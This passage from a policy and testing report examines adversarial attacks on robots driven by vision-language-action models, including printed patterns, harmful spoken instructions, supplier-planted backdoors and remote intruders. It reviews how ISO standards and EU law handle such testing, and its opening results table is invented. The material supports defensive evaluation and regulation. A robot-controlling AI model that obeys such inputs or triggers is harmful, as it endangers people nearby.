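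The results below are invented to show how to read such a table. A group is either the ten real trials for one search or ten control trials in one layout. A group counts if at least one of its trials ended in a hazardous outcome. The brackets give 95% intervals, or the one-sided bound where the count is zero.

| Condition | Round 1: trials | Round 1: groups | Round 2, after repair: groups |
|---|---|---|---|
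| No attack | 0 of 300 | 0 of 30 (0–9.5%) | 0 of 30 (0–9.5%) |
| Controls | 2 of 300 | 2 of 30 (2–21%) | 2 of 30 (2–21%) |
| Instructions | 9 of 300 | 4 of 30 (5–30%) | 0 of 30 (0–9.5%) |
| Printed patterns and objects | 41 of 300 | 11 of 30 (22–54%) | 2 of 30 (2–21%) |
| Altered pictures and text | 96 of 300 | 19 of 30 (46–78%) | 0 of 30 (0–9.5%) |
| Hidden triggers | 0 of 300 | 0 of 30 (no bound) | 0 of 30 (no bound) |

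After the first round, the maker added a digital signature to every picture and instruction sent over the network, put knives in a closed tray, restricted commands that involve heat, and trained the policy on scenes with printed patterns. The second round used new searches, and the intruder also tried to get around the signature. Without an attack, the robot completed 83% of its tasks before these changes and 80% after them, so it passed while still able to do most of its work.

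The maker does not release this version, because printed patterns and objects still led to hazardous outcomes in two groups, where the robot spilled hot tea. The controls led to spills just as often, which suggests that any unfamiliar object near the cup can cause a spill and that a visitor would need no skill to cause one. The maker could use cups with lids or withdraw the tea task, and then test the changed robot again.

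If a row shows zero outcomes in 30 searches, up to 9.5% of attackers with the stated budget and method might still succeed. A maker that sells thousands of robots may want to lower that bound to 1%, which would take 300 searches per family. The trigger row has no bound because the supplier chooses the trigger, and a random sample of objects does not represent that choice.

### Errors that make a report misleading

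A tester who attacks only the policy should not report its wrong outputs as physical outcomes, and should state which parts of the robot were running.

Counting failed tasks as hazards can also hide whether a repair worked. Suppose printed patterns caused 190 of the 300 tasks in the invented first round to fail. Reporting only the 63% failure rate would hide the 14% of trials in which somebody could have been hurt, and a repair that improved task success might leave that 14% unchanged.

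Testing a new defence only against old attacks makes it look stronger than it is. If all 11 dangerous designs from the first round failed against the retrained policy, a tester who stopped there would report complete success, even though new searches found two more designs that worked.

Dropping aborted runs is especially misleading because operators tend to press the stop when a trial is about to go wrong. Suppose an operator aborts 12 of 300 trials and the other 288 show no hazard. The hazard rate is zero if the aborted runs are dropped, but 4% if all 12 would have ended in contact. The report should give both figures and count the operator's stops separately from those triggered by the robot's safety functions.

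A maker can also accidentally ship a different version from the one it tested, for example after a late update or a change from 8 to 16 movements between pictures. The report should therefore include hashes of the tested files and the controller's settings, and someone should check them against those of a robot from the production line.

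## What robot safety standards require and where they stop

The kitchen robot's tester had to choose the attackers, the number of searches and the rule for releasing the robot. For many other hazards, standards specify the test and the result needed to pass. ISO 13482, for robots that serve people, and ISO 10218, for industrial robots, do not seem to include an equivalent test for an attack on the policy.

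ISO sells its standards, so much of the detail is not public. The free preview of the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 goes as far as the clause on estimating risk, and the preview of its revision stops partway through the definitions. Both previews include a full table of contents, which shows what the requirements cover but not how strict they are.

### How ISO 13482 works

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), the current edition, covers three types of robot: mobile servant robots, which move around and do tasks such as handling objects; physical assistant robots, such as exoskeletons; and robots that carry people. The kitchen robot is a mobile servant robot. The standard excludes toys, medical devices, industrial and military robots, and anything that flies, floats or travels faster than 20 kilometres per hour.

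The maker follows the risk assessment method of ISO 12100. For the danger of scalding someone with tea, the steps might look like this:

1. **List the hazards.** The maker starts from an annex of typical hazards and adds those particular to its robot, such as a cup of tea tipping over a child.
2. **Design them out.** It fits the cups with lids, or drops the tea task.
3. **Add safeguards.** It limits the arm's speed while the robot carries a cup.
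4. **Inform the users.** The manual warns them to keep small children away from a robot carrying hot drinks.
5. **Verify.** The maker shows with objective evidence that the robot meets the requirements.

Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. After taking all its measures, the maker must evaluate the remaining risk and prove that it is acceptable. The acceptable level depends on the application and the intended use. According to ISO (2014), there were no fixed numbers for collisions because no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain and injury limits existed at the time.

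The maker also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that it did not intend but that may result from predictable human behaviour. A teenager who tells the robot to frighten a sibling fits this definition well. A visitor who leaves a printed pattern on the worktop fits it less well, because he isn't using the robot, and a supplier who planted a backdoor months before the sale fits even less. A maker could therefore assess the risks carefully and still leave out three of the four attackers in the threat model.

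### How the 2014 edition treats wrong decisions

ISO expected these robots to make mistakes, so it requires the maker, when listing hazards, to pay particular attention to uncertainty in the robot's autonomous decisions and to the harm that wrong ones could cause. The maker must also consider uncertainty about the objects a servant robot handles, and unexpected movements by people or animals, such as jumping in front of the robot. A separate clause, 5.12, covers hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions in about a page.

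The rules for estimating risk allow adversarial testing. ISO requires the maker to design suitable methods case by case, and to validate its testing or measurement methods if it relies on numerical values. The kitchen robot's maker could submit its 1,200 attacked trials as evidence about wrong decisions, with a justification for each threshold. Another maker could test its robot on 50 ordinary household objects, record no wrong decisions and argue that the risk is acceptable. The public text does not rule out the second approach, although it would not show whether a printed pattern can steer the arm.

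The definition of a "safe state" as a condition in which the robot does not present an impending hazard also makes delayed harm easy to overlook. A robot that leaves a towel on a hot hob, rolls back to its charger and switches off arguably meets that definition while the towel starts to burn. The maker could still list the fire as a hazard.

### The companion test methods

In 2020, ISO published ISO/TR 23482-1, a technical report of test methods for the standard. The methods are guidelines, and manufacturers choose the tests and their settings based on their own risk assessments (ISO, 2020).

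Some of the tests are specific. To check for electric shock, the tester probes the parts that a user can touch with artificial fingers and measures the voltage. The tester does this on a new robot and on one that has been through a lifetime's typical use. The room must be between 10 and 30 °C unless the maker has specified other conditions. Another 15 tests check whether a mobile robot stays stable as it brakes, accelerates, turns, or crosses slopes, steps and gaps.

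Only one test covers autonomous decisions. It tests object identification and applies to every type of personal care robot. The contents list has headings for its principle, apparatus and procedure but none for pass/fail criteria, unlike the tests for noise, surface temperature and contact force. Some other tests also lack that heading, and an annex contains information for evaluating results, so a criterion may appear elsewhere.

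Object identification is hard to test in a VLA model because the model outputs only movements, so the tester has to infer what it recognised from what the arm does. A robot with a separate recognition module can output a label such as "knife", which the tester can compare with the object on the table. The HazardArena trials showed that a model can recognise an object correctly and still act dangerously.

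The tests also cover the kitchen robot's five hazardous outcomes unevenly. The methods for measuring collision injury, contact force, protective stop distance and speed near obstacles on the ground help with a robot that strikes someone or moves too fast near them. No test heading refers to a blade too close to a person, a hot spill, or a hazard left behind after the task. The object identification test is the closest match for those three.

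The closest thing to a security test concerns command devices. The tester checks how the robot responds to several controllers at once, to an unintended controller, and to a lost wireless connection. This might reveal that the robot responds to a neighbour's remote control, and perhaps to an intruder's. It would not reveal that the robot acts on a false picture sent to the policy, because the picture arrives as information about the room, not through a command device.

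ISO also warns that few people had tried the methods when it published the report. Too few laboratories had the equipment for a formal round robin, in which several laboratories run the same test and compare their results. In 2020, laboratories had not yet confirmed that they could agree on stopping distances, so a common test for attacks on a learned policy was still a long way off.

### What the revision adds

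ISO put a revised text, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), to a vote between August and November 2024. The revision covers professional service robots as well as personal ones, and drops the clauses on robots that carry people. Its scope is primarily human safety, whereas the 2014 edition also includes pets and property where appropriate.

Clause 4.12 of the draft, "Autonomous decisions and actions", has the same five parts as most of the clauses around it: a general part, inherently safe design, safeguards, information for use, and verification and validation. A test of the policy could belong in the last part. However, the clause starts on page 34 and the next one on page 35, so all five parts fit into little more than a page, while a binding annex on how reliably safety functions must perform takes 17 pages.

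One of the annexes gives an example of how to evaluate a robot that boards lifts, and another gives an example for braking distance, which suggests that ISO describes tests when it has them. No annex title mentions the evaluation of autonomous decisions.

The draft has a new clause on cybersecurity and data privacy, with measures for managing access privileges and keeping operation stable, and a new heading on protection against unauthorised use. Judging by these headings, the requirements would help against a remote intruder who tries to change the robot's settings or send it commands. They would probably not help against the visitor's printed pattern, which enters through a camera that is working as designed. Access control would not stop the teenager either, because the family allows him to talk to the robot.

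The draft also lists more than 40 other standards that a maker needs in order to apply it. They cover subjects such as batteries, noise, lasers, corrosion and the reliability of control systems. None is specifically about machine learning or cybersecurity, and no heading in the draft mentions machine learning. A maker who wants to test a neural network would therefore have to find a method outside the draft and the standards it lists.

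In June 2026, ISO's page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the revision as a final draft awaiting formal approval. It had been at that stage since July 2025. ISO may have published it by now, and the final text may differ from the 2024 draft, so a maker should check the status and the wording of clause 4.12 before relying on either.

### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

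A VLA-controlled arm in a factory comes under ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. The Robot Report explains that Part 1 covers the robot's design and manufacture, and Part 2 covers its integration into a complete application or robot cell, including safeguards. The American edition, R15.06, adopts both parts. The trade association A3 planned a third part for companies that use the robots. That part could matter for security because those companies decide what objects and signs the robot's camera sees.

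The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Robotics — Safety Requirements — Part 1 Industrial Robots* (2024), a draft national edition of the international text, lists the main changes to Part 1. The revision divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements. It introduces a test for the maximum force of each arm in Class I. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety.

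The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 also includes the requirements for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066, which is the source of the ANNIE constraints and the minimum-distance formula. A tester should now take the limits from the revision and check figures from older papers against it.

Van der Hoeven reports in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the American edition replaces "cobot" with "collaborative application". The change suits VLA-controlled robots because the danger depends on the task as well as the arm. It also makes the assessment harder. An integrator can describe an application that moves one kind of box between two shelves, but an arm that accepts any spoken instruction can begin a different application with each one.

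The cybersecurity requirements address whether an attacker can change the force limit. Together with the force test, they offer some protection against an intruder who wants the arm to press harder, even if the force test was not designed for that purpose. A printed pattern that makes the gripper open above someone's foot needs neither excessive force nor access to the controller, so a robot vulnerable to it could pass both checks.

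### Standards for balancing robots

Humanoid robots need their own rules because cutting their power can make them fall. ISO is developing these rules as ISO 25785-1, which covers mobile robots that stay upright by balancing. *ARC* (2026), a paper on the governance of autonomous robots, cites it as a committee draft, which comes before the wider vote that the ISO 13482 revision went through in 2024. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) describes the standard as intended for industrial robots, so a humanoid that folds towels in a home may remain under ISO 13482.

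Work on test methods for humanoids has concentrated on balance. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* summarises an 18-month study in which a group at the engineering association IEEE found gaps in existing standards, including ISO 10218. The group called for new tests of stability and falling, and for guidance on how humanoids should interact with people. According to The Robot Report, the group also wanted a way to classify humanoids and make their behaviour easier for people to interpret.

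Better stability tests would also help against attackers if they included a search for the worst moment for a robot to stop, but neither summary of the group's work mentions deliberate attacks.

ISO has also started work on requirements common to service and industrial robots. ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, was a working draft in April 2026. As a type B standard, it could in principle set one method for all robot makers to test a learned policy. But its scope excludes service robots under ISO 13482 and industrial robots under ISO 10218, so the current draft would cover neither the kitchen robot nor an ordinary factory arm.

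### Looking for a test in each standard

To specify an adversarial test, a standard would need to define the adversary, what the tester presents to the robot, how many trials to run, and what result counts as a pass. The table shows how much of this each document specifies. The last column gives the source of each answer, which is never the complete text of the standard.

| Document | Adversary | Test input | Number of trials | Pass threshold | Basis |
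|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | None visible, only foreseeable misuse | None visible | None visible | "Acceptable" risk, which the maker has to justify | Preview up to risk estimation, then headings |
| ISO/TR 23482-1:2020, test of autonomous decisions | None visible | Objects to identify | Unknown | No heading for one | Preview of the opening clauses, then headings |
| ISO 13482 revision, 2024 draft | Unauthorised users, judging by headings | None visible for autonomous decisions | None visible | None visible for autonomous decisions | Preview up to the definitions, then headings |
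| ISO 10218:2025 | Cybersecurity where it affects safety | Force test for Class I arms; none known for the policy | Unknown | Unknown | List of changes in the Indian draft, trade press |
| ISO 25785-1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Title and stage of the draft |

"None visible" does not mean "none", because the verification part of clause 4.12 could contain a sentence about misleading inputs, and the cybersecurity clauses could name particular attackers. A complete test method is much less likely to be there, since its inputs, trial numbers and thresholds would hardly fit on a page with four other parts.

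These answers do not cover UL 3300, an American standard for service and entertainment robots, or Chinese standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. A maker that sells in those markets would have to ask the same four questions about each standard.

### Whether ISO 13482 should be more specific

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 covers too little. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety in a home depends on how the person and the robot affect each other. The robot's movement changes what the person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. He accepts that the standard addresses wrong decisions and unpredictable behaviour, but objects that it has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement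 for hazards that arise from this interaction.

Lee says engineers cannot solve the problem by restricting where the robot works, because people buy a home robot to cope with children, visitors, pets and clutter. He also asks whose way of walking and whose tolerance of risk should set the baseline. Older people are often the intended users, but he says the groups writing the standard do not systematically include them.

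The two editions give some support to his point about the baseline. In 2014, ISO wrote that future editions might contain more complete numbers for children, elderly people and pregnant women. But the 2024 draft repeats a footnote from the first edition that leaves makers to judge whether the figures in certain other standards, including one on how fast people approach a machine, suit elderly people and children.

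The introduction to the interview criticizes the revision more broadly, for neither setting limits nor proposing testing methods for human-robot collaboration. This may go too far, because the draft has binding requirements for the performance of safety functions and the 2020 companion already contains tests of contact force. Lee's criticism is narrower and more defensible, but it concerns ordinary family life, and he does not discuss attackers. A standard could address his criticism by including tests with elderly users and crowded rooms, and still contain no test with a printed pattern.

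ISO explains in the introductions to both editions why it keeps the requirements general. The hazards depend on the type of robot, its purpose, and how people install, program, operate and maintain it. Many hazards in the standard do not apply to every robot, and the same hazard can be serious in one robot and trivial in another. ISO therefore has each maker assess its own product, because a single fixed test would make some makers check for dangers their robots cannot cause and might miss the worst danger of an unusual design.

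The Robotics 24/7 trade article *Rethinking robotic safety* argues that much current practice assumes pre-programmed paths, for which an engineer can work out and document the worst case using ISO 12100. Because learned behaviour varies from run to run, the article proposes using software to adjust safety zones as the robot works. Like other limits on movement, these zones would do little to stop a robot arm from slowly pouring hot tea over somebody's lap.

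ISO's argument against requiring a fixed list of patterns, phrases or household objects is convincing, because the list would suit some robots badly and makers could train their policies to pass it. The argument is less convincing as a reason to leave out a method altogether, since ISO could require every maker to state which attackers it considered, how many trials it ran and what result it had decided in advance to accept. The maker of a kitchen robot could still choose different answers from the maker of an exoskeleton.

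## What EU law requires of an AI-controlled robot

Robot safety standards let a maker choose which attackers to consider and what counts as passing, and EU law largely does the same. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples but gives no method for testing against them. Those provisions stopped applying directly to AI in machinery in July 2026. Equivalent provisions are due in a separate law, the Machinery Regulation, by August 2028, and will cover only high-risk AI. A VLA model that controls a warehouse arm may well fall outside that category.

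### What Articles 9 and 15 require

Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The maker must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate the risks that could arise from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

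The kitchen robot's maker followed this pattern by setting its release rule before the first trial. Another maker could choose the share of dishes put away as its metric and 90% as its threshold. Article 9 ties the thresholds to the robot's intended purpose, which never includes being attacked, so it does not clearly exclude that choice.

Article 15 addresses attacks more directly, requiring an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components, and to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The poisoning provision covers the backdoor that Zhou and colleagues trained into OpenVLA, and the provision on inputs covers the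 printed patches of Wang and colleagues.

The article does not specify the attacker's budget, the number of trials or the highest acceptable share of successful attacks. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. It also fits some attackers badly. The teenager in the kitchen, for example, is an authorised user, so his instructions count as foreseeable misuse under Article 9.

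The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the July 2026 changes in the text of the Act. Those changes altered which products Articles 9 and 15 apply to, but left the wording of both articles the same.

### The change of July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Articles 9 and 15 of the Act apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A laws. Most of the Act does not apply to products covered by Section B laws, such as aircraft and cars, and its requirements bind their makers only through those product laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026.

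The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding measures that supplement or amend parts of an EU law. These measures must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with its articles on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and must give a level of protection consistent with that Act. The substance of Articles 9 and 15 should therefore return in them. However, EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the measures' effect will depend on their exact content.

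Article 25 of the AI Act obliges the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. A tester could use such an agreement to get the model's weights for a white-box attack. But the Commission has no duty to carry this article over into machinery law.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery moves to Section B |
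| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements for machinery, through delegated acts; Articles 9 and 15 for high-risk AI in Section A products |

If the Commission is on time, the move does not itself delay the requirements, because the same law postponed the duties for AI in Section A products to the same day. If the Commission is late, or if Parliament or the Council objects to a delegated act, neither set of requirements will apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The amendments contain no fallback for that case.

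### What the Machinery Regulation requires without the delegated acts

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces an older directive in January 2027. Its general safety requirements apply whether or not a machine contains high-risk AI. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, list malicious third parties among the risks of digital technology. They call for proportionate measures, limited to protecting the product's safety.

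Section 1.1.9 of Annex III covers protection against corruption. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software. These rules fit a tampered update or an intruder who replaces the model's weights.

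Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may later change settings in a way that could create a hazard. Robey and colleagues switched off a robot dog's obstacle avoidance by dictating code, and that robot would have trouble meeting this rule.

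Further rules apply to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation does not define. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. An engineer can define the movement space of a VLA-controlled arm quite easily, but not the task of an arm that accepts any instruction.

The table compares how the two laws treat the kitchen robot's four attackers, supposing that both applied to it.

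| Attacker | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager with harmful instructions | Foreseeable misuse, Article 9 | Foreseeable misuse, in the risk assessment |
| Visitor with a printed pattern | Adversarial examples, Article 15 | Malicious attempts, section 1.2.1 |
| Supplier who plants a backdoor | Data or model poisoning, Article 15 | Malicious attempts, section 1.2.1; section 1.1.9 for later changes |
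| Remote intruder | Unauthorised third parties, Article 15 | Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 |

Section 1.1.9 probably does not cover a printed pattern, because the pattern corrupts no software or data. Section 1.2.1 covers it if the policy is part of the control system and the attack is foreseeable. The policy very likely is part of the control system, since it chooses the robot's movements, and after several years of published patch attacks a maker would struggle to call them unforeseeable. The maker could still argue that resisting them was not "appropriate to the circumstances", for example because no stranger ever enters its customer's warehouse.

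### When AI in a robot counts as high-risk

AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it is a product or a safety component of one, and that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an independent organisation, usually a notified body designated by a national authority, checks the product before sale.

The amended definition makes a component a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The first condition would not normally cover a VLA model, whose purpose is to get work done. The text of the law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also adds an exclusion for AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or user assistance. The next paragraph overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure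 or malfunction would endanger health and safety, which could include one controlling a robot that unloads a dishwasher.

A policy that can tip boiling water over a child therefore appears to be a safety component. Its maker could reply that the safety-rated controller removes the danger, but that would be a poor answer for hot water, which the controller cannot detect, even though it would be a good one for excessive speed. The maker could also cite a recital of the new law, under which the provider determines the system's intended purpose and AI does not gain a safety function merely by being built into a regulated product. But that recital concerns only the AI's purpose, and the articles also cover the consequences of its failure.

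The condition about third-party assessment is harder to meet. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation, this assessment is compulsory for six categories of machinery. Two of them involve machine learning: safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure, which would include a model slowing the arm when a person approaches but not a model that only moves boxes.

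The same policy can thus be a safety component under the AI Act, because its failure is dangerous, but not require a third-party assessment under machinery law, because its purpose is not to protect people. It is then not high-risk, and the future delegated acts will not cover it. Under this reading, which courts have not yet tested, a learned model that detects people could, oddly, face stricter rules than the one that moves the arm.

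### Whether fixed weights can be self-evolving

Most VLA models do not learn while they work. The maker trains the model, fixes its weights and installs it. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such a model still has self-evolving behaviour, because its behaviour emerged from training and it can respond to patterns it has never seen. On this view, a learned system counts as self-evolving because it is unpredictable, even if it stopped learning before it was installed. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems and would gain business from a broad reading.

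The argument that the rule covers a VLA model with fixed weights fits the rule's purpose, because an engineer cannot work out from the weights what the arm will do, whether or not they later change. But "self-evolving" most naturally describes a system that changes by itself, and a model with fixed weights always gives the same distribution of outputs for the same inputs. The recitals of the Machinery Regulation similarly describe machines that "can learn to perform new actions" and risks from an intended evolution of behaviour during the product's life. The regulation's list of safety components also has a separate entry for software that ensures safety functions, which would cover a fixed neural network without calling it self-evolving.

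The narrow reading of "self-evolving" is better for a model that stays the same until the maker replaces it. A memory of recent images, as in π0.7, does not change this, because the weights stay fixed. The answer is less clear for a fleet that sends its recordings to the maker and receives retrained weights every month. If the maker checks and releases each version, this looks like a series of software updates, and the risk assessment must cover the updates the maker foresees at the time of sale. If the robots retrain themselves without such a check, their behaviour is self-evolving on either reading.

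If a policy performs no safety function, the question does not affect third-party assessment. It still matters for the rule about staying within a defined task, because that rule applies to self-evolving control systems in general.

### A warehouse arm, a home robot and a surgical robot

The table gives the likely position of three robots whose movements come from a VLA model with fixed weights.

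| | Warehouse arm | Home robot | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy a safety component under the AI Act? | Yes, if its failure can injure someone | Yes, for the same reason | Yes |
| Main product law | Machinery Regulation | Probably the Radio Equipment Directive | Medical Devices Regulation |
| Is the AI high-risk? | Only if self-evolving AI performs a safety function | Probably not | Yes |
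| Do Articles 9 and 15 apply? | Only through delegated acts, and only if the AI is high-risk | Probably not | Directly, from August 2028 |
| Who assesses conformity? | The maker, or a notified body if self-evolving AI performs a safety function | The maker, for physical safety | A notified body |

Suppose a warehouse arm moves boxes, and a laser scanner and a safety-rated controller stop it when a worker comes too close. The VLA model performs no safety function, so the maker can assess the arm without a notified body. From January 2027, the maker must show that the control system withstands foreseeable malicious attempts, but can choose how to show it. If the maker removes the scanner and relies on the VLA model's cameras to detect workers, the model performs a safety function. Whether this requires assessment by a notified body depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". Under Intertek's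 interpretation it does, and the AI also becomes high-risk.

Machinery law can cover a robot used at home, and it expects makers to allow for consumers' lack of experience. But the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use. Those with Wi-Fi, such as some washing machines, come under the Radio Equipment Directive instead. The kitchen robot does housework and uses Wi-Fi, so it may come under that directive too, although, unlike a washing machine, it moves around and takes any spoken instruction. Its maker should settle early which law applies.

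If the kitchen robot is radio equipment, it comes under the Radio Equipment Directive, which stays in Section A, so Articles 9 and 15 could apply directly. However, the directive lets makers assess physical safety themselves, and the amended AI Act disregards any third-party assessment that a product needs solely because of other risks, such as radio interference. The robot is therefore probably not high-risk, and the machinery rule on malicious attempts would not cover it. So a robot that carries knives and hot tea around children could have fewer specific duties concerning attacks on its policy than a robot arm in a fenced warehouse.

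Medical devices remain in Section A, and a surgical robot needs a notified body, which will check compliance with Articles 9 and 15 as part of the medical assessment. Existing medical notified bodies can do this for a transitional period if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Even these duties could shrink, because the Commission has to specify by August 2027 where equivalent requirements in product law may replace those in the AI Act. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before August 2028 can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For a robot whose behaviour depends on its weights, it will matter a great deal whether new weights count as a significant change.

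### What a maker can rely on before August 2028

A company that sells a warehouse robot arm in 2027 must meet the general requirements of the Machinery Regulation, but no AI-specific ones from the delegated acts. Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, a manufacturer may gain a presumption of conformity by following those written for the AI Act. This is of little use for now, because those standards are late and the presumption covers requirements that the delegated acts have not yet set.

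The Commission adopted standardisation request M/605 for machinery on 20 January 2025, and the European standards bodies accepted it. The request covers AI-powered safety features and is meant to build on the general standards for the AI Act. High-priority standards were due by January 2026, and the request stays valid until 2034. But at the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), held in April, the standards bodies' rapporteur knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He suggested this might be partly because few machines seem to use AI-based safety systems.

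In draft minutes from April 2026, the European Commission (2026) said its first decision citing standards under the new Regulation was upcoming and a priority. The Digital Omnibus has since added a duty to request standards that help makers comply with the AI Act and product laws together. M/605 and this new duty both concern AI in the roles that the law regulates, so neither will necessarily lead to a test for a robot-control policy that only moves boxes.

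Work on protection against corruption has advanced further. The standards bodies are drafting prEN 50742, which IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes as a framework for dealing with targeted attacks and human error. On 5 November 2026, the Commission's expert group endorsed a draft chapter of official but non-binding guidance on sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions, which would be the natural place to explain "self-evolving".

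### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network, including the warehouse arm and the home robot. Makers must sell these products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them against unauthorised access and supply security updates. The Act also covers online services that the maker provides and the product needs, so the kitchen robot's maker would have to include its rented server in the assessment. Since September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. These rules address problems such as the flaw in Unitree's wireless set-up function.

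They probably protect against a printed pattern no better than the cybersecurity clauses in the ISO 13482 revision do, and no single software update is likely to remove the weakness the pattern exploits.

High-risk AI that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. This rule does not cover accuracy or robustness. It currently helps none of the three robots, because Article 15 does not apply directly to the warehouse arm, the home robot is probably not high-risk, and the third robot is a medical device, which the Cyber Resilience Act excludes.

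### Testing in real homes and workplaces

The Digital Omnibus added Article 60a to the AI Act, which lets EU countries permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products, including machinery. The tests check conformity with Articles 8 to 15, although those articles no longer apply directly to machinery. Before allowing the tests, a country must adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The maker must then agree on a testing plan with the national authority.

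Many of the conditions come from the Act's existing rules for real-world tests. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw, people who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection, and a test may normally last no more than six months. The new article omits their condition that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded, which would be hard to meet for a robot because physical harm, such as a burn from spilled tea, cannot be undone.

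Article 60a permits tests but does not require them, and it does not mention attacks. Laboratory trials are limited because the tester chooses the scenes, and tests under the article could help with this. Several months in real workplaces would show which objects, signs and interruptions the robot meets, and the tester could use them to design attacks for the fenced area. Nobody should run those attacks among participants, even with consent. A maker whose policy is not high-risk falls outside the article and has to follow the ordinary rules on product and work safety.

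### The dispute over moving machinery

Machinery makers wanted one law and one assessment. Before the change, a vision system that detects people near a machine could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. At the 2025 expert meeting, Ireland asked whether a maker would need two notified bodies, and the Commission could not yet give a definite answer. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, so a duplicate assessment would have been a burden. Parliament approved the amending law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

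Trade unions and EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected. One of the law's recitals supports part of the case against the move by stating that the AI Act already allowed makers to combine AI risk management and quality management with the procedures they use under product law. The Commission could have explained how to do this for machinery, as it must now do for the products that remain in Section A.

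Article 26 of the AI Act obliges employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace. Workers lose this right when the AI is high-risk because of its role in machinery. Article 26 no longer applies to such AI, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. Those acts add health and safety requirements, so they are also unlikely to include rules on what a warehouse robot's cameras record about the people around it.

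The move may or may not lead to more specific rules on testing against attackers. The AI Act is worded generally partly because it has to cover software for hospitals, banks and schools as well as robots. The Commission can be more specific when it writes only for machinery, and could require the kind of test method that seems to be missing from ISO 13482. If it just copies Article 15's wording into the Machinery Regulation, the maker of the warehouse arm will still have to decide alone how many printed patterns to try.

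## Why the gap persists and what a test requirement would have to contain

If the Commission copies Article 15 into machinery law, robot makers will look to technical standards for the missing test. Committees working on AI, computer security and road vehicles have each written parts of such a test. The public text of their documents does not specify how many printed patterns to try on a kitchen robot, or which movements should count as a failure.

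### The closest draft

The nearest match is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI. It is meant to support the part of Article 15 that deals with attacks. Its testing clause, about four pages long, has headings for issues that the kitchen robot's tester had to settle alone: resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, the attacker's assumed knowledge, red teaming (in which testers play the attacker), the events that trigger a new test, and acceptance criteria.

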